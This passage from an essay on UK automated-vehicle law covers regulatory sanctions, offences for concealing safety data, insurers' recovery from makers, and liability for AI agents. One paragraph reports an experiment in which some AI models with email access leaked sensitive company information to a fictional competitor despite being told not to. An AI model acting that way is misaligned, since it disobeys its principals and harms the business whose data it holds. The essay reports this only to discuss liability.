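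When the car commits an infraction, the Secretary of State can act against the ASDE even if the company was not careless. The main exception is an infraction caused wholly by the operator's breach of the requirements placed on it, for which the operator can face sanctions instead. Penalties are not meant to be automatic. A human driver who stops in a box junction may get a £130 fine, but the Commissions expected that, if a self-driving car did the same, the regulator would ask the ASDE how and why it happened before choosing a sanction.

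A compliance notice under section 34 orders the company to do something that makes similar infractions less likely, such as correcting the software or keeping its cars away from a junction. A redress notice under section 35 orders it to put right or compensate for what road users have suffered. Section 36 allows financial penalties, up to a maximum that ministers must set by regulations and may link to turnover. If they set the maximum low, a large company could treat the penalties as a running cost.

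Suspending or withdrawing the authorisation is a much greater threat, because one authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type. The Secretary of State can do either after a single infraction, and can suspend on suspicion of one while inquiries continue. The company can make its case, though in an emergency only after the suspension has begun, and can appeal to a tribunal if the decision was unreasonable. During a suspension, people can still drive cars that have ordinary controls. Users who could not reasonably have known of the suspension keep their immunity.

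### Hiding safety information

Sections 24 to 27 make it a crime to mislead the regulator, which will depend on what companies disclose about their own cars. A company commits an offence if it gives the Secretary of State false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide such information when required. It has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Anyone who destroys or alters the information to keep the truth from the regulator also commits an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

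The maximum prison sentence rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. The Law Commissions gave the example of a company that conceals two tests, one with a cyclist and one with a pedestrian, showing that its sensors work badly at night. If the same fault later causes the car to hit a tree in the dark and its occupants die, the aggravated offence should apply even though neither test involved a tree, but it should not apply to a death in daylight.

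The company may have to nominate someone to be responsible for its information. If the company commits one of the basic offences, that person is also guilty unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

### Who still pays the victim

The 2024 Act moves criminal and regulatory responsibility, but the insurer still owes the victim compensation under the 2018 Act. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*, a law firm's guide, is therefore misleading about accidents when it describes the new legal actors as potentially "liable for accidents and driving offences". The provisions on ASDEs do not give an injured cyclist a new right to sue an ASDE. She can still try negligence or product liability, with all the difficulties of those claims.

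A redress notice comes closest to such a right, since it can order an ASDE to pay her, and she can then recover the money as a debt. But only the Secretary of State can issue one, or a traffic commissioner (an independent regulator of bus and lorry operators) if regulations transfer the power. Redress notices may be more useful for losses that the insurer does not cover, because they extend to "inconvenience or annoyance". A company whose stalled cars block a road all morning might have to compensate the drivers stuck behind them.

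### The position in December 2026

None of this applies to any car yet, because the Secretary of State cannot authorise a vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the industry body ITS UK supports the draft as a strong and sensible foundation. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the government would put the final statement to it in 2027, subject to the consultation's outcome.

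The draft also leaves out the handover from car to user, which the UK government intends to cover in other rules. The government has yet to consult on the details of authorisation. The target for full operation is the second half of 2027. Until a car is authorised, nobody can be its user-in-charge, so the person supervising a Wayve car in London has no immunity under the Act if the car runs a red light.

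## Who bears the final cost, and how the scheme compares with an employer's liability

After the insurer of a self-driving car has paid an injured pedestrian, it can try to recover the money. If the fault lay in the car, it would claim against the maker or the software developer. Whether those companies pay in the end matters to others besides insurers, because only the companies can correct the fault.

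### Why the maker may not pay

The insurer takes over the pedestrian's claim, along with her problems of proof. Goudkamp adds that product liability claims seldom succeed in the United Kingdom. It can be hard to tell which company in a corporate group was responsible, or to enforce a judgment against a company based abroad. He gives these as reasons for sparing victims such claims, but they apply to insurers too. They help explain why he expects insurers mostly to pursue other drivers, whose British insurers will pay a judgment.

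Some losses fall outside strict product liability. If the car wrecks a shopfront, its insurer must pay for the repairs, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers only damage to property meant for private use. To recover that money from the maker, the insurer would have to prove negligence.

Goudkamp points out that when recovery fails, people who pay insurance premiums in the United Kingdom bear the cost, even if the responsible company is overseas. This seems hardest on private owners, who pay for the failings of software they cannot inspect or change. In the Department for Transport's 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the government expects a robotaxi fleet's licensed operator to be responsible for insuring it. If the operator also developed the driving software, a bad crash record will raise its own premiums without anyone having to prove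 a defect. If one company takes the bookings and another wrote the software, as with Uber and Wayve in London, their contract will decide who bears the cost of higher premiums.

Goudkamp suggests that Parliament could have required makers to insure their cars, or to set money aside for claims, before entering the British market. It could also have taxed the sale of automated vehicles or set up a state compensation fund. He thinks it gave these ideas too little thought. The government did consider having injured people claim on their own insurance, but rejected this as "too disruptive and costly at this stage". Some American states make manufacturers liable, and Morgan mentions makers who have publicly promised to accept liability for crashes their cars cause. Such a promise would be worth much more to a British insurer if the maker put it in a contract.

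### The data an insurer needs

An insurer must know whether the car was driving itself before it can decide whether it owes a victim anything under the 2018 Act. It needs far more data to recover its payout from the maker, because it must also find out why the car behaved as it did.

The Law Commissions recommended in 2022 that cars record the date, time and location whenever a self-driving feature is switched on or off, and whenever the car issues a transition demand or detects a collision. They wanted this data kept for 39 months, which covers the three years a victim normally has to sue and another three months to retrieve the data. They also wanted whoever controls the data to have a legal duty to disclose it to insurers when it is needed to decide a claim fairly and accurately.

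The 2024 Act does not impose that duty, but it allows the government to include data-sharing requirements in authorisations and operator licences. The Department for Transport accepts the recommendation but says only that it will consider making disclosure mandatory. Unless it does, insurers will have to reach agreements with the companies that hold the data.

Draft United Nations rules would require more detailed records of a collision, including sensor data, the car's movements, and the braking and steering that the system requested. If these records showed that the sensors detected a pedestrian two seconds before impact but the system did not request braking, the insurer would have some evidence for a claim against the maker. The guidelines behind the draft do not specify how long anyone must keep the records. The department is considering 39 months for data needed to investigate insurance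 claims, and plans to consult on what that includes.

Even 39 months may be too short a time to keep the data, because in England and Wales a child injured at age six can usually sue until she is 21. An insurer can ask for a copy if it hears about the crash at once, but if it first hears ten years later, the data may have been deleted.

The department put ten questions about insurance to the industry in December 2025. It asked whether insurance could help show that an ASDE is financially sound, and how much product recall cover costs. It also asked whether fleet operators need new kinds of policy, and how to protect privacy if insurers receive more data. It did not ask whether insurers will be able to recover money from makers. The department does mention recovery from the ASDE, but the insurer would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

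The replies and commentary in 2026 suggest that the industry is worried about this. *Call for Evidence*, a response by the insurance law firm DAC Beachcroft, supports mandatory data sharing in a standard form. The firm expects investigations to be difficult mainly because companies own the data and store it in formats that need special tools to read. Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation* describes mandatory disclosure as "a pivotal unresolved issue" and says it is still undecided whether insurers will get more than basic data on the system's status. In June, *Intact’s Scaife unpicks software liability in motor claims* (Hughes, 2026) reported that Jess Scaife, of the insurer Intact, thought motor insurers were not yet ready for the liability and recovery problems these vehicles will bring.

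In November, *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?* (Allchorne, 2026) advised insurers to avoid asking for more than core data sets if they can. That is sensible when the only question is whether to pay the victim, and should reduce arguments about privacy. But data on who was driving will rarely show that the software was defective.

The insurer may also run out of time to sue the maker, because it has only two years to do so after settling with the victim. DAC Beachcroft finds that police investigations of serious crashes typically take 18 to 24 months, and thinks the regulator's investigations of automated vehicles could take longer. If an insurer settles after three months and the investigation takes 30, its claim will expire before the investigation ends. An insurer that pays promptly, as the 2018 Act intends, may therefore have to sue before it has the best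 evidence.

### Insurers as regulators of the makers

Morgan argues that the 2018 Act turns insurers into indirect regulators, although nobody in Parliament described it that way. Insurers can charge more to cover a model that crashes often, which makes it harder to sell. They can also sue its maker, and are better placed to do so than victims because they have money, expertise and records of many crashes, and can choose a test case that would make no financial sense on its own.

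Suppose an insurer has paid 300 cyclists £4,000 each after crashes involving the same model. The insurer might spend £200,000 on experts to recover the total of £1.2 million, which no cyclist would do to recover £4,000. It would still have to show that the defect caused each crash, but if it won the first case, the maker would have good reason to settle the others.

Morgan also gives two reasons why this may not happen. Some insurers will have commercial relationships with makers that they don't want to damage, and makers may withhold data, especially if they have set up their own insurers. He thinks withheld data may be less of a problem than people suggest, because insurers can refuse to cover an uncooperative maker's cars or insist on fitting their own recording devices. But refusing cover will have little effect if the maker can insure the cars itself.

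Morgan's main objection is that the Act gives insurers no new grounds for suing manufacturers, so they face the same difficulties victims faced. Unless Parliament reforms product liability, he expects the loss to stay with the insurer when the automated car itself caused the accident. The Law Commission's current proposals would remove some of these difficulties, but they are a long way from becoming law.

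Insurers may not try very hard to recover their costs from makers either. If every insurer faces similar losses on a model, each can raise its premiums instead of suing. A successful test case would also help rival insurers who had paid nothing towards it. Higher premiums still put some pressure on makers, but an owner comparing cars may not notice that one costs £60 a year more to insure. For privately owned cars, the regulator's power to suspend an authorisation is probably a much stronger reason for a maker to fix its software.

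### The comparison with vicarious liability

Like the 2018 Act, vicarious liability gives the victim someone solvent to claim against, but the two work differently.

| | Insurer under the 2018 Act | Employer under vicarious liability |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | An accident caused by a listed, insured car while driving itself | An employee's wrong that is closely connected with the job |
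| Who pays | The car's insurer | The employer, usually through its insurer |
| Whether the victim must prove a wrong | No | Yes, the employee's |
| Which losses count | Death, injury and most property damage | Whatever the employee would be liable for, sometimes including purely financial loss |
| Whom the payer can pursue afterwards | Anyone else liable to the victim, such as the maker or another driver | The employee, in theory, and anyone else who shares the liability |
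| Who is under pressure to prevent harm | The insurer directly, and the maker through premiums and recovery claims | The employer, which can train, supervise or dismiss the employee |

The 2018 Act is better than vicarious liability for a victim who cannot prove that anyone did wrong, but worse for someone who has lost only money, because it gives them nothing.

Recovery also matters much less to an employer. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his own father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father, then used the company's rights to recover the money from the son. The House of Lords allowed this, but insurers were embarrassed enough to agree not to do it again unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully. Employers' liability worked well enough without such recovery, because the business that chose the driver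 and organised his work was still paying. A motor insurer doesn't control a car's software in the same way. If it cannot recover from the maker, the company that could have prevented the crash may pay nothing towards the victim's compensation.

### Treating a machine's conduct like an employee's

In *Tort Law and AI* (2024), Morgan argues that Parliament should create a form of vicarious liability for AI in commercial settings, which would make the business that uses a machine pay for harm the machine causes. He again wants to keep the law neutral between equally risky technologies, and he adds that victims should not lose rights because a business has replaced its employees with machines.

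An accountancy firm's software agent might make a mistake in a client's tax return that leaves her with a £6,000 penalty. If a junior accountant had carelessly made the same mistake, the firm would be liable. With the agent, the firm can argue that it chose good software, tested it and checked a sensible sample of its work. If a court agrees that this was reasonable care, the client may get nothing, unless the firm promised her a correct return. Under Morgan's proposal, the firm would pay for the agent's mistake as it would for the junior's.

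The proposal would also cover a machine that disobeys instructions. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an employer was liable when its bus driver obstructed a rival's bus, even though it had forbidden him to do so. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) describes an experiment in which a developer gave 16 AI models access to email and sensitive information at a fictional company. Some leaked information to a fictional competitor, even after being told not to. Under a rule like the one in *Limpus*, a business whose AI agent did this could not avoid liability by showing that it had forbidden the leak.

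Parliament could get round the rule that a machine cannot commit a wrong by telling courts to treat the machine's conduct as an employee's. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's broader view is harder to answer. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports its conclusion that English law can largely deal with harms caused by AI without a special regime, because victims can already use contract, negligence and other established claims. Many victims do have such claims, but the client in the tax example may not if the firm took reasonable care.

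A court would also need a standard for judging the machine. Morgan notes that Parliament never considered whether to hold self-driving cars to the standard of a human driver or of a "reasonable robot". The human standard is familiar and fits his aim of preserving victims' rights. It need not discourage a firm from using a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people, though it may seem unfair when some of those mistakes are ones no careful person would make. Suppose a firm's staff carelessly get five in every 10,000 returns wrong, while its software gets two wrong in ways no careful person would. Even if the firm has to pay for both of the software's mistakes, it pays for fewer than before.

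The human standard works less well for tasks that no person could do, such as checking thousands of card payments a second. A court would have to compare the system with other software, using expert evidence about what competing products could do at the time. The claim would then start to look like the product liability cases that victims can't afford to bring.

It is also debatable whether the business using the machine should pay. An employer can retrain a careless employee, but a firm that rents an agent from a developer may not be able to change how the agent works. Like the motor insurer, the firm may then pay for a fault that only someone else can correct. It can still choose a different agent, restrict what the agent may do, or check more of its output. It can also negotiate for the developer to cover its losses, though a small firm will have little bargaining power.

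Morgan limits the proposal to commercial settings, so it would not cover a family whose own car injures a cyclist. It would fit a robotaxi company, but the cyclist would then have to prove that the car drove worse than a careful human, which she does not have to do under the 2018 Act.

### Whether the scheme could serve other AI agents

The Law Commission published its discussion paper on AI in July 2025 to raise awareness, and the paper proposes no reforms. According to Wiggin's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI and the law*, the Commission warns of "liability gaps", in which no person or company is liable for harm an AI system causes. Many businesses may contribute to one system, because developers make their models available to others, who train them further and build them into products. The Commission also expects AI agents to start dealing with one another, which will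 make responsibility even harder to trace.

The Commission also worries that businesses may struggle to get appropriate insurance if they don't know who would be liable, and that projects may never start as a result. If projects go ahead without that cover, injured people may get no help or may have to rely on public money. The paper ends by discussing whether AI systems should have legal personality, though the Commission thought that those of 2025 might not be advanced enough to justify it. Legal personality would let a victim sue the system itself, but somebody would still have to decide who provides the money or insurance to pay her.

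The 2018 Act avoids that problem because it builds on insurance that every motorist must already have. There is no general duty to insure software agents, but some professionals must carry liability insurance. Solicitors, for example, must be insured against claims by their clients, and Parliament could require those policies to cover an agent's mistakes even when the solicitor was not careless.

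The Act also covers a single activity, driving on roads and in other public places, so an insurer can estimate the risk from years of crash records. The Law Commission gives the example of an AI agent that plans a holiday, choosing the destination and booking the flights and hotel. The same agent might also answer a landlord's emails, and an insurer asked to cover anything the agent might do would have little basis for setting a premium.

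Nobody authorises such an agent before use, but the government must list or authorise a car before the scheme applies to it. A regulator could perhaps approve an agent for one narrow task, such as issuing repeat prescriptions. To approve a general office agent, it would have to assess a product that changes with each new model and each tool the user connects.

Recording what the agent did should be easier, since software can log every message and payment, often in more detail than a car can record a crash. The difficulty is deciding who was in control. If the agent drafts a contract and a tired employee approves it after ten seconds, the log will show that a human made the final decision, although she may have contributed almost nothing. A statute would have to specify whether that counts as the agent acting by itself.

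The biggest difference is the kind of harm. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the taskforce expects negligence claims over AI to generally involve professional negligence or statements made by AI. Most of these losses will be financial, and the 2018 Act excludes purely financial loss. A car crash usually injures a few people in one place, but a fault in a popular AI agent could cause losses for thousands of businesses at once. Insurers find it difficult to cover so many simultaneous losses and would probably insist on a low limit.

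Unlike a cyclist hit by a robotaxi, many people who lose money through an office agent will have a contract with the business that used it. Morgan's proposal seems to suit them better than the British motor scheme, because it can cover financial loss and does not depend on authorisation or on a single defined activity. It would not guarantee that the business could pay, so Parliament might still need to require insurance for the riskiest uses.

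The motor scheme would be easier to adapt for machines that move in public, such as delivery robots and drones, because they do a limited job, can injure strangers, and could carry the same kind of recorder as a car. The Civil Aviation Act 1982 already sets a similar rule for aircraft, under which the owner generally has to pay for damage the aircraft causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. The Law Commission is working on the law for autonomous aircraft, and will have to consider whether that rule still puts the cost on the right person when software flies the aircraft.
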